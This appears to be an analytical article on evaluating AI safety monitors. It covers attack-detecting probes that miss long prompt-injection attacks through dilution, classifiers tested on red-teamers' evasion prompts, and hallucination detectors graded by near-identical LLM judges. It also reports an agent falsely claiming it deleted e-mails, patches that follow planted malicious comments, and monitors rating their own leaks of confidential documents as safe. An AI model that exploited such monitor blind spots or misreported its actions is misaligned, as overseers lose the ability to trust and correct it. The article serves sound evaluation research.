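An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations. Suppose it has learned to give each attack token 3,000 times the weight of any other token. In the 100-token prompt, the attack gets nearly all the weight and the score is close to 4. In the long prompt, the 50 attack tokens count as much as 150,000 ordinary ones, but the prompt has 899,950 of those, so the attack gets 14% of the weight and the score is −0.29.

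Taking the highest value avoids this dilution, since the score is 4 at any length. But every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If a harmless token has a probability p of getting a stray high value, and these errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at one in a million, this is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000.

Using the maximum token score can still be the best choice for moderately long texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared ways of combining token scores to detect invented facts in a model's answers. On one model, the maximum's lead over the average grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points of AUROC when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, though the prompts and the mix of labels also changed. These results are little evidence of how well the maximum would work on texts of a million tokens.

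### Scoring ten tokens at a time

Google's researchers first tried a design called MultiMax. It has several scorers, called heads, and adds up the highest value that each one finds. This solved the dilution problem, but some versions raised a great many false alarms. The design they selected for further work lies between an average and a maximum:

1. A small neural network transforms the activations at each token.
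2. Each of ten heads gives every token a value v and a weight α.
3. For every run of ten consecutive tokens, the head calculates the weighted average of the values.
4. The probe takes the highest of these averages for each head and adds them up.

For the run ending at token t, the average is

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, with j from t − 9 to t.

In the example, the attack completely fills several runs, so a single head gives a score of 4 regardless of prompt length. If the weights are equal, a stray token with a value of +4 among nine ordinary ones gives an average of −0.5, which doesn't trigger an alarm. The stray token can still trigger one if it also has a large weight.

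The results match this arithmetic well:

| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe, ten-token runs | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
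| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

In the researchers' own figures, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long inputs and missed most of the attacks, as expected from dilution. This contradicts their statement at one point that attention probes raise too many alarms on such inputs. The percentages imply a test set of about 231 long attacks, of which the attention probe missed 203 and the selected probe missed seven. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as the new design but took 22 times the computing resources.

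The gain was mostly in handling length. The selected probe still missed 26% of gradual attacks and 42% of story attacks, compared with 36% and 43% for the attention probe.

The test on long prompts was also less independent of the probe's design than the training data suggests. The researchers chose the design after comparing candidates on the test sets, and their automated search for new designs used feedback that included some long prompts. To find out whether the selected probe handles length in general, a developer could test it once on long inputs of another kind, such as years of e-mail.

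### One threshold for every domain

The researchers set each probe's threshold to minimize weighted error on validation data, a separate set of ordinary short prompts and short attacks. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on benign security questions 2. They then kept each threshold fixed for all nine test sets.

An operator can't choose a new threshold for each prompt. At its fixed threshold, the 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 1% of short harmless prompts but 82% of long ones. A tester who set a new threshold for the long prompts could have reported a low false-positive rate on them too, and the problem would have appeared only in service.

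The researchers changed the weights once. Missed attacks originally had a weight of 1, which led to very high miss rates. For the selected probe, the change reduced missed long attacks from 10.0% to 3.0% and raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.4% to 1.2%. They published both sets of results, so readers can see how much the weights affect the error rates.

They also used the weights to combine the nine error rates into one total, which can hide a complete failure in one domain. The published totals are consistent with first averaging the rates within each of the three kinds of error. If they were calculated this way, missing every long attack would add only about 1.8 points, as much as flagging another 4% of long harmless prompts. Under the original weights, the attention probe had a lower total error than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.94% versus 1.32%), although it missed 92% of long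 attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%.

### What AUROC hides

AUROC is a detector's average recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Most of that range is useless to an operator. A detector that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 2% and everything above would have an AUROC of 0.98, but an operator who could tolerate only a 1% rate would never get a correct alarm from it.

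*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a milder version of this. The researchers gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out a mailbox, and put them under pressure with conflicting orders, broken tools or limits on searches. One agent used up its searches, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the e-mails. The researchers call such an explicit false claim falsification. They fed transcripts from Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on that model's activations. They scored each trajectory, the complete record of a task, by its highest token score.

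The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. Its recall depended heavily on how many false alarms the researchers allowed:

| Share of neutral turns flagged | Trajectories with falsification caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

The researchers measure false alarms per turn but recall per trajectory, and trajectories average 16 turns. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 2% per turn would mean at least one false alarm in about 28% of honest trajectories.

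However, the errors must be more concentrated than that, assuming the AUROC compares whole trajectories. At the 2% threshold, the probe missed 16 of the 37 bad trajectories. Any honest trajectory above the threshold outranks all 16, which lowers the AUROC. If more than 14 of the 295 honest trajectories were above the threshold, the AUROC would be below the reported 0.979. So the probe flagged at most 5% of honest trajectories, probably because its false alarms tend to occur in the same trajectories. An operator who reviews whole tasks would need the exact figure, which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

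Even the recall of 56.8% may be an overestimate. The researchers used real trajectories for both training and testing, and don't describe how they kept the training and test data apart. The labels came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also wrote some of the training dialogues.

Another of the agent monitors that Gao tested had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the bad cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, short of the 80% required in advance. Tehabsim and colleagues found that recall can also vary widely while the overall AUROC changes relatively little. Their detector for the Mistral model relies on a sample of reference prompts, and it caught anywhere from none to all of one family of jailbreaks depending on which prompts were sampled.

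### Alarm volume when misuse is rare

As in the airline example, most alarms can be false when bad cases are rare. If π is the share of prompts that are attacks, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of short harmless prompts and caught 91.4% of short attacks. If a service received a million short prompts a day and 100 of them were attacks, the probe would raise 91 correct alarms and 6,999 false ones a day at those rates. Only 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. If attacks were ten times as common, 12% would be correct with the same error rates.

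*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) did a similar calculation for detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. When attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alarms for each correct one. If they made up 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

The same study found that the kind of harmless material matters as much as the rarity of attacks. The same is true of the Gemini probe, which flagged 6.7% of benign security questions. A security company whose staff asked mainly such questions would get nearly ten times as many false alarms per prompt as the service in the example, so a false-positive rate measured on general traffic wouldn't apply to that company.

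Having a stronger model check the doubtful cases can reduce the number of alarms. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower total error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. This advantage needs confirming, because the error bars overlap and the paper is inconsistent about how the combination's thresholds were chosen. It says in one place that they were set on validation data and in another that the results come from varying thresholds on the test data.

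Developers can measure how often a detector raises alarms by running it on live traffic without acting on the alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of a two-stage system for Anthropic's Claude models. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. This measurement requires no labels, but without them developers can't tell how many attacks the system missed.

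### Prompts written against other classifiers

To measure missed attacks, developers need examples that resemble what real attackers write. Anthropic had a useful source in 2025, when Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, looked for cheap ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They trained their detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts came from two sources:

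- About 4,000 were dangerous questions that the researchers had altered, for instance with ciphers or translation. Some of the alterations did not occur in training.
- About 2,500 came from outside testers who had tried to get past other classifiers, which protected different Claude models. These testers knew nothing about the new detectors.

The second group is closer to real use than most held-out data, because people wrote the prompts while trying to defeat a working defence, whereas a model wrote Google's story attacks. But the Anthropic researchers kept only prompts whose replies an existing output classifier had flagged as harmful, so the test omits any prompt whose harmful reply that classifier missed. The study also combines both groups in its scores, so readers can't see how well the detectors did on the testers' prompts alone.

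The paper's main measure is better suited to rare misuse than ordinary AUROC is. The researchers calculated the area under the recall curve only for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, whereas it makes up less than 1% of the total in an ordinary AUROC. They preferred this to recall at a single false-positive rate, which they found too noisy.

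A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest dedicated classifier tested. A second probe used the highest value reached by a moving average that gives half the weight to the newest token and half to everything before it. This probe performed about as well as a classifier that takes 2% of the compute needed to run the main model, while adding almost no compute itself.

The same kind of moving-average probe looked much less promising when Google tested it on its own data. The probe missed only 1.7% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of benign security conversations. Half the weight is on a single token, so one stray value can almost set off an alarm by itself. The Anthropic study doesn't give separate results by length, and a developer could not have learned from its good overall score that prompts of a million tokens might be a problem.

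The study also provides direct evidence that comparing detectors only on data like their training data can lead developers to choose the wrong one. Some of its classifiers reused most of the main model and retrained only the last few layers. On data like the training data, these had clearly higher losses (a measure of prediction error) than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test prompts. A developer who looked only at those losses would have rejected some of the best low-compute detectors.

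Prompts written to evade another classifier don't measure what happens when attackers adapt to the detector being tested. A fixed held-out domain can't measure this either, because its prompts don't change in response to the detector.

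## Hallucination detectors scored against labels written by a language model

A hallucination is a statement that a language model has invented or got wrong, such as a false date or a court case that never happened. A person labeling hallucinations may have to check every sentence of an answer against pages of source material. This is slow, so many researchers have another language model write the labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) measured how this affects a detector's score. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, from Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, includes human labels and four sets of faulty labels.

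### How people labelled TRIVIA+

Each example consists of an article, a question about it and a model's answer. The articles average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Three models wrote the answers, and 18 trained annotators labelled them in four steps:

1. They marked each sentence of an answer as supported by the article, contradicted by it, not mentioned in it, or supplementary (a remark that doesn't bear on the question).
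2. For the first third of the data, two annotators marked each sentence. If they disagreed, two more joined, and then another two if there was still no clear majority.
3. For the rest, the researchers dropped the least reliable annotators and had three people mark each answer.
4. The majority decided the label of each sentence. A single contradicted or unmentioned sentence made the whole answer a hallucination.

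Under the last rule, a true answer can still count as a hallucination. In the paper's example, an answer gives the correct dates for the Battle of Gettysburg and adds that the battle caused over 50,000 casualties. The answer counts as a hallucination because the article gives no casualty figure.

By majority label, 35% of the 3,224 answers were hallucinations. These labels, which Chen and colleagues call clean, are imperfect. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The "true" scores below are measured against these labels, so they are also imperfect.

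### Four sets of faulty labels

| Label set | How the researchers made it | Differs from clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | A judge decided whether the article supported every part of the answer | 25% |
| Dissenting worker | They picked an annotator at random and used that person's label wherever it differed from the final one, adding annotators as needed | 15% |
| Dissenting label | They replaced random final labels with the label of someone who had disagreed | 15% |
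| Random flips | They reversed random labels | 15% |

They then scored five detectors against each set. The first was a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. The few-shot detector added three examples to those instructions, and the optimised detector used a version of them that an Anthropic tool had rewritten. SelfCheckGPT has a model generate several more answers and checks whether they are consistent with the original. The last detector was Mistral-7B, fine-tuned here on clean labels. The table gives each detector's accuracy.

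| Labels used for scoring | Judge | Few-shot | Optimised | SelfCheckGPT | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.9% | 73.8% | 71.8% | 75.7% | 72.7% |
| Language model | – | 93.0% | 91.3% | 74.7% | 68.5% |
| Dissenting worker | 72.4% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 71.0% | 71.6% |
| Dissenting label | 70.7% | 68.4% | 67.0% | 69.2% | 66.5% |
| Random flips | 66.4% | 65.6% | 64.8% | 57.8% | 60.5% |

SelfCheckGPT was slightly better than the few-shot detector on clean labels, but the few-shot detector led by 18 points on the language model's labels. A developer who had only the language model's labels would have chosen the worse detector.

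The judge has no score on the language model's labels because those labels appear to be its own verdicts, on which it would have scored 100%. The labels and the judge have the same instructions and the same accuracy, 74.9%. The few-shot and optimised detectors gained so much because they are close variants of that judge.

Chen and colleagues conclude more broadly that detectors based on language models look better on such labels. They rely mainly on F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall:

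F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 rose for all four detectors scored this way, but accuracy fell for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model. One reason is that F1 tends to rise when bad cases become more common. The judge's precision and recall imply that it labeled about 47% of the answers as hallucinations, compared with 35% in the clean labels. That change alone would raise the F1 of a detector that flagged everything from 0.52 to 0.64. The increase in accuracy for the two variants is therefore better evidence of inflation than the rise in F1.

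### Why shared mistakes raise a score

Suppose that a detector is wrong on a share d of all cases, the grader is wrong on a share g, and both are wrong on a share b. There are only two possible labels, so when both are wrong, they agree. They also agree when both are right, which happens in a share 1 − d − g + b of cases. (Subtracting d and g removes the cases where both are wrong twice, so b has to be added back once.) The detector's measured accuracy is the sum of the two:

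agreement = 1 − d − g + 2b

With d = 0.20 and g = 0.10, the detector's true accuracy is 80%. Its measured accuracy depends on b:

| How the mistakes overlap | b | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same case | 0 | 70% |
| Independently, so that b = d × g | 0.02 | 74% |
| The detector makes half of the grader's mistakes | 0.05 | 80% |
| The detector makes all of the grader's mistakes | 0.10 | 90% |

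Measured accuracy minus true accuracy is 2b − g, where g is the share of cases the grader gets wrong and b is the share that both the grader and the detector get wrong. Measured accuracy is therefore too high whenever the detector is wrong on more than half of the cases that the grader gets wrong. Mistakes they share count as successes, while the detector's correct verdicts count as errors when only the grader is wrong.

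The formula also gives b when the other three numbers are known. For the few-shot detector, d is 0.262, g is 0.251 and agreement is 0.930, so b is about 0.22. The detector was also wrong on roughly 88% of the examples the judge got wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, the detector's measured accuracy would have been 62%, well below its true accuracy of 73.8%.

The random flips provide a check because they are independent of the detectors. Under independence, the judge and its two variants should score 67.4%, 66.7% and 65.3%, and each measured score is within about a point of the predicted one.

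The labels from dissenting annotators fall in between. If exactly 15% of these labels were wrong, the judge and its variants made 42% to 44% of the same mistakes in the dissenting-worker set and 32% to 36% in the dissenting-label set. If the mistakes were independent, the overlap would be 25% to 28%. Answers that divide human annotators are apparently also hard for the detectors, but the overlap stays below half, so the measured scores are still too low.

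These calculations don't work for SelfCheckGPT or the fine-tuned model. The researchers chose both detectors' thresholds to maximize F1 on the test data, so relabeling that data could change the detectors' verdicts as well as the answers they were scored against.

### Shared mistakes without a shared model

A detector and a grader can make the same mistakes even when the grader is not a language model. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied detectors that flag an answer when the model seems unsure of it. One detector multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token. Each probability is below 1, so a long answer looks more doubtful than a short one. Some graders also penalise length. A common one, ROUGE-L, measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, and extra words lower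 the score. The detector can therefore flag a long correct answer that the grader also marks wrong.

Santilli and colleagues scored eight hallucination detection methods with seven graders. Answer length alone worked about as well as real detection methods when the grader measured similarity to the reference answer, but it ranked last when the grader was a language model. The researchers recommend language models as graders because they agreed best with human labels on 450 answers.

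That recommendation doesn't contradict the results from TRIVIA+. A language model is a fairly independent grader for a detector that multiplies probabilities, but a poor grader for a detector that is nearly the same model with nearly the same prompt. Santilli and colleagues warn about using one model as both detector and grader. They expect this to inflate scores only to a limited extent because judges make few mistakes, but the judge on TRIVIA+ was wrong a quarter of the time.

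The judge's instructions also affect which mistakes it makes. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared seven judges with human labels on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. One prompt asked whether the reference answer supported everything in the model's answer. Another asked whether the answer was factually correct, and said that missing information is not the same as a contradiction. Each judge labelled 300 answers from Mistral-7B:

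| Judge | Prompt | Correct answers called hallucinations | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | support | 144 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | factual correctness | 40 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | support | 28 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | factual correctness | 24 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | support | 65 | 43 |
| Llama-3-8B | factual correctness | 2 | 117 |

GPT-5.4 followed the first prompt strictly and rejected nearly every correct answer. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar results with both prompts, while Llama-3-8B raised too many alarms with the first and too few with the second. A developer can't infer from a judge's general ability how it will interpret an ambiguous instruction.

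Correct but unsupported details caused many of the false alarms. When Valjakka and colleagues removed these details from the answers, the false-positive rate under the support prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A detector that flags long, detailed answers would share many of these mistakes, so it would look better than it is. TRIVIA+ intentionally requires strict support, because its answers are supposed to stay within the article. The Gettysburg answer is therefore a hallucination in TRIVIA+, but it would be correct in a quiz if its casualty figure is right.

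### Prompted errors and natural ones

The test answers matter as much as their labels. Instructing a model to write a false answer is easier than waiting for it to make a mistake, and the answer then seems to need no separate labeling. HaluEval, an older benchmark, contains answers that GPT-3.5 wrote this way. RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ instead contain mistakes that models made while trying to answer.

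Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on each benchmark's own training examples. It reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, 67.1% on RAGTruth and 66.3% on TRIVIA+. (A figure caption in the paper puts the natural results at 66% to 69%.) Half the HaluEval answers are hallucinations, compared with about a third or fewer in the other two sets, which lowers F1 on natural errors even for an equally good detector. AUROC doesn't have this problem:

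| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| Judge | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |

The judge, which had no training on any of the benchmarks, did about as well on natural errors as on prompted ones. The fine-tuned detector was nearly perfect on prompted errors but had almost no advantage over the judge on TRIVIA+. This suggests that the prompted answers contain a shortcut. But the benchmarks also differ in size and article length, and HaluEval's answers come from a single model. To isolate the effect of prompting, researchers would need prompted and natural errors from the same model on the same questions.

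Labels based on the prompt can also be wrong. A model told to write a false answer may write a true one, and an answer collected as correct may contain an unprompted mistake.

The detector was trained on part of each benchmark, so none of these results comes from a held-out domain. Its AUROC of 0.777 on TRIVIA+ measures performance on familiar sources. The paper suggests training the detector on one benchmark and testing it on another as future work.

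### Changing the annotator

Researchers who can't afford many human labels can have a second model label the test data and see whether the detector's score changes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, did this for probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is writing. Claude Sonnet 4 had labelled the training data with the help of web searches. For the check, both it and Claude Opus 4 labelled the same 224 test answers:

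| Probe on | AUROC, Sonnet 4 labels | AUROC, Opus 4 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.910 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.933 | 0.941 |

The probes did slightly better on the labels from Opus than on those from Sonnet. This is good evidence that they hadn't learned mistakes that only Sonnet makes, since such mistakes should have made them do worse on Opus's labels.

The swap can't reveal mistakes that both annotators make. Both models come from Anthropic, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate weaker models, especially ones from their own provider. The instructions may also cause shared mistakes. Sonnet's instructions were to treat obscure claims sceptically and to mark anything it couldn't verify as "Insufficient Information", which the researchers counted as a hallucination. In a separate test with errors planted in rephrased Wikipedia text,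 this procedure found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details it labelled. If Opus follows the same instructions in the same way, it will flag many of the same obscure but true details, and the probe may too.

The check would be stronger with an annotator from another company that used a different search tool and a differently worded prompt. Researchers should also report how often the two annotators disagree. If the annotators gave the same label to nearly every detail, researchers would learn little about the probe from a stable AUROC.

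Only people or reliable records can expose mistakes that all the models share, and people have to judge without seeing the model's answer. Obeso and colleagues had a person check 50 of Sonnet's labels blind, and the two agreed on 84%. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), by contrast, the people who settled disagreements between human annotators and language models had often seen the model's detailed reasons, and they tended to side with the model. This kind of check can't show whether the model was right or just persuasive.

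A human check of a judge's labels also applies only to the kind of material checked. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* reports that its judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with human labels on 95.3% of short answers from one benchmark. The paper cautions that this doesn't establish that the judge's labels are accurate on long answers, where the judge had no reference answers and relied on its own knowledge.

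### Different models for training and test labels

A detector trained on one model's labels may learn that model's mistakes, which then count as correct if the same model labels the test data. Chen and colleagues trained their fine-tuned detector on the judge's labels and tested it on clean ones. Its accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 72.7% after training on clean labels. They did not measure its accuracy when the judge labeled both the training and test data.

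Using different models to label the training data and the test data avoids the most direct form of the problem. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to mark the wrong parts of solutions to mathematics problems. Four cheaper models labelled the training data, and GPT-5 and o3, both from OpenAI, labelled the test data. The largest detector had an F1 of 64.6% on wrong solutions from one benchmark. It beat three of the four models that had labelled its training data, so it had not simply copied any of those three.

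But the training annotators are not fully separate from the test graders. Two of the four training annotators, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, are also OpenAI models, and all six annotators had the same instructions. The researchers also combined the four sets of training labels with weights chosen to match "ground-truth" scores on a small sample. In this study, ground truth comes from the models that label the test data, so the test graders influenced the training labels.

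In the same study, the researchers replaced one of the two graders, o3, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they moved from mathematics to programming. The detector's F1 fell from 64.6% to 49.4% on one programming benchmark and 41.3% on another, and either change could have contributed to the drop. A further experiment suggests that the change of domain was an important cause. After training on both subjects, the detector scored 73.6% and 70.2% on the same programming tests, so the new labels were not unusually hard to match. Keeping both graders the same across the two domains would have separated the effects more directly.

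### When the verdict is part of the answer key

Min and colleagues also scored GPT-5 and o3 as detectors, against test labels the two models had written together. GPT-5 had an F1 of 86.7% and o3 had 82.0%, ahead of o4-mini at 71.4%. They may well be better detectors, but each had the advantage of being scored partly against its own labels. Scoring GPT-5 against o3's labels alone, and o3 against GPT-5's, would remove this direct advantage.

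This is incorporation bias, the fault in the study where surgeons looked at the X-ray whose predictions they were supposed to test. QUADAS-2, a 2011 checklist for judging studies of diagnostic tests, has reviewers check whether the people who made the reference diagnosis knew the result of the test under study. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) estimated that the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in sick patients divided by the odds in healthy ones, was about 1.3 times as high in studies without blinding. *Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) estimated a factor of about 1.4 for incorporation itself, but with so much uncertainty that there may have been no effect.

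A factor of 1.4 is modest. If a test correctly classifies 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones, multiplying its odds ratio of 16 by 1.4 is equivalent to raising both rates to just under 83%. By comparison, the few-shot detector on TRIVIA+ gained 19 points. In medicine, the test result is usually one of several pieces of evidence for the final diagnosis, whereas the labels on TRIVIA+ came entirely from a judge almost identical to the detector.

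## Models that judge their own actions

AI agents often review their own work. A coding agent may check its own patch before merging it, and the airline could ask its assistant at the end of each chat whether it had done anything wrong. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are too lenient in these reviews. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. A test for this bias keeps the action the same and changes only how it is presented, unlike tests of self-preference, which compare a model's outputs with someone else's.

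### One action in two places

A conversation with a language model alternates between user turns and assistant turns, which contain the model's own replies. Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings in three formats:

- In a fresh context, a user's message contains the action and asks the model to rate it.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
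- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in one reply.

They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four main datasets:

| Dataset | Action to be rated | Did the rating model produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | a patch for a reported bug in real software | yes |
| Code risk | a patch with a security flaw | yes |
| Computer use | a click or reply in one of 200 scenarios, half of them phishing or scam e-mails | no |
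| E-mail agent | forwarding confidential documents to outsiders | yes |

The researchers needed bad patches that the models had written themselves. For the correctness test, they chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, and used the software's tests to tell which patches worked. For the risk test, they planted comments in the code, supposedly from its maintainers, that encouraged unsafe practices such as insecure database queries. They kept only patches that followed the comments.

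On code correctness, AUROC measures how well the ratings separate patches that pass the tests from patches that fail:

| Format | The monitor's own patches | Another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | – |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these figures. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but according to a caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the two columns differ in the monitor as well as in who wrote the patches. This difference doesn't affect the drop within the first column.

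The 0.99 is also surprisingly high for a model that only reads the code. Commenting on a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*, one reader noticed that most monitors seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. That would be odd if their ratings tracked correctness so closely.

The other datasets show the same leniency. In one test, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted comment when the conversation presented the patch as the monitor's own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

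*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports mean risk ratings for 65 high-risk computer-use scenarios on a scale from 0 to 100. The mean fell from 82 to 61 when the action appeared in the model's previous turn, and by 15.6 points in the same-turn format. The researchers had scripted these actions, so a model's risk ratings can fall even when it did not choose the action itself.

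The size of the bias varies between models, but the only table of averages for each model, which covers essays the models had not written, is hard to interpret. The average shift ranges from +0.74 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to −2.42 for Gemma 3 27B, and is negative for seven of the ten models. According to the table's caption, negative values mean that a model was harsher on itself. But the text says that models generally rated essays as less harmful when they appeared to be their own. If the figures are changes in the harmfulness rating, a negative value means leniency and the caption is backwards.

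### What a test on fixed examples misses

Developers usually test a monitor on a saved set of actions because they can reuse the set for every new version. If the set contained other models' patches, a developer would have measured an AUROC of 0.99 in either self-review format. In deployment, the monitor would rate its own patches and reach only 0.89 or 0.92, depending on the format.

The threshold can also fail. Suppose a developer blocks every patch rated below 5 because all faulty patches got 4 or less in testing. If the monitor rates its own faulty patches two points higher, those that would have got 3 or 4 now pass. This would happen even if good patches also gained two points, in which case the AUROC would not change. In GPT-5's ratings, faulty patches gained more than good ones, so the ranking also got worse.

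A realistic test needs the agent's own actions, in the format the monitor will see in use. Agents rarely misbehave unprompted, but hard bugs and planted comments can produce enough bad actions. The tester can have the monitor rate each action twice, once in the agent's conversation and once in a fresh context. The difference between the two ratings measures the bias from judging its own actions without needing labels, though the tester needs labels to find out how often the monitor is right.

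Letting the monitor reason for longer does not reliably fix the bias. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code, and found no consistent change in the bias.

### Labels that say who did the work

In a fresh context, Khullar and colleagues also told the monitor that it had written a patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. Each monitor's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. They conclude that stating authorship does not by itself cause the bias.

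Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labels do affect the scores models give. To get material that carried no trace of its author's writing style, they had each of ten models choose 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story ideas, 30 times over. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

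In the blind round, nothing indicated who had made a selection. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections, but some models simply chose better than others. The researchers separated these influences with a statistical model:

score = constant + β × (own selection) + judge's severity + selector's quality + effect of the particular selection

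The remaining self-preference, β, was +0.18 points with all ten judges, and 0.003 after the researchers excluded two that gave nearly everything the same two scores. Such a judge will seem to favour its own selections if other judges rate them poorly.

When the researchers kept all ten judges and let β vary between them, average self-preference was not significant on any quality. But β typically differed between judges by 0.41 to 0.63 points, so some judges may still have shown self-preference.

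For the labelled round, the researchers paired one of a judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had scored almost equally in the blind round. They showed the judge each selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. The last two columns show how much the average score changed from the blind round.

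| Judge | Own minus others' selections, blind | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
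| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

Every judge gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label, by 0.43 points on average. Whether the judge had actually made the selection changed the score by only 0.02. Even Grok 4.3 and the smaller Qwen model, which scored their own selections lower than others' in blind scoring, favoured selections labelled "own".

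### Why the two studies disagree about labels

The disagreement is partly about how large a shift has to be to matter. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 corresponds to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, slightly more than the half point that Khullar and colleagues' ratings stayed within. But when Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.196 on a scale from 1 to 10, well within half a point. Khullar and colleagues were looking for the cause of much larger shifts, so they could reasonably dismiss an effect this small.

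In the table above, about two thirds of the average label effect comes from lower scores for work labelled as another model's, so a researcher who compared "you wrote this" with no label would find a shift of only about 0.15 points on the seven-point scale.

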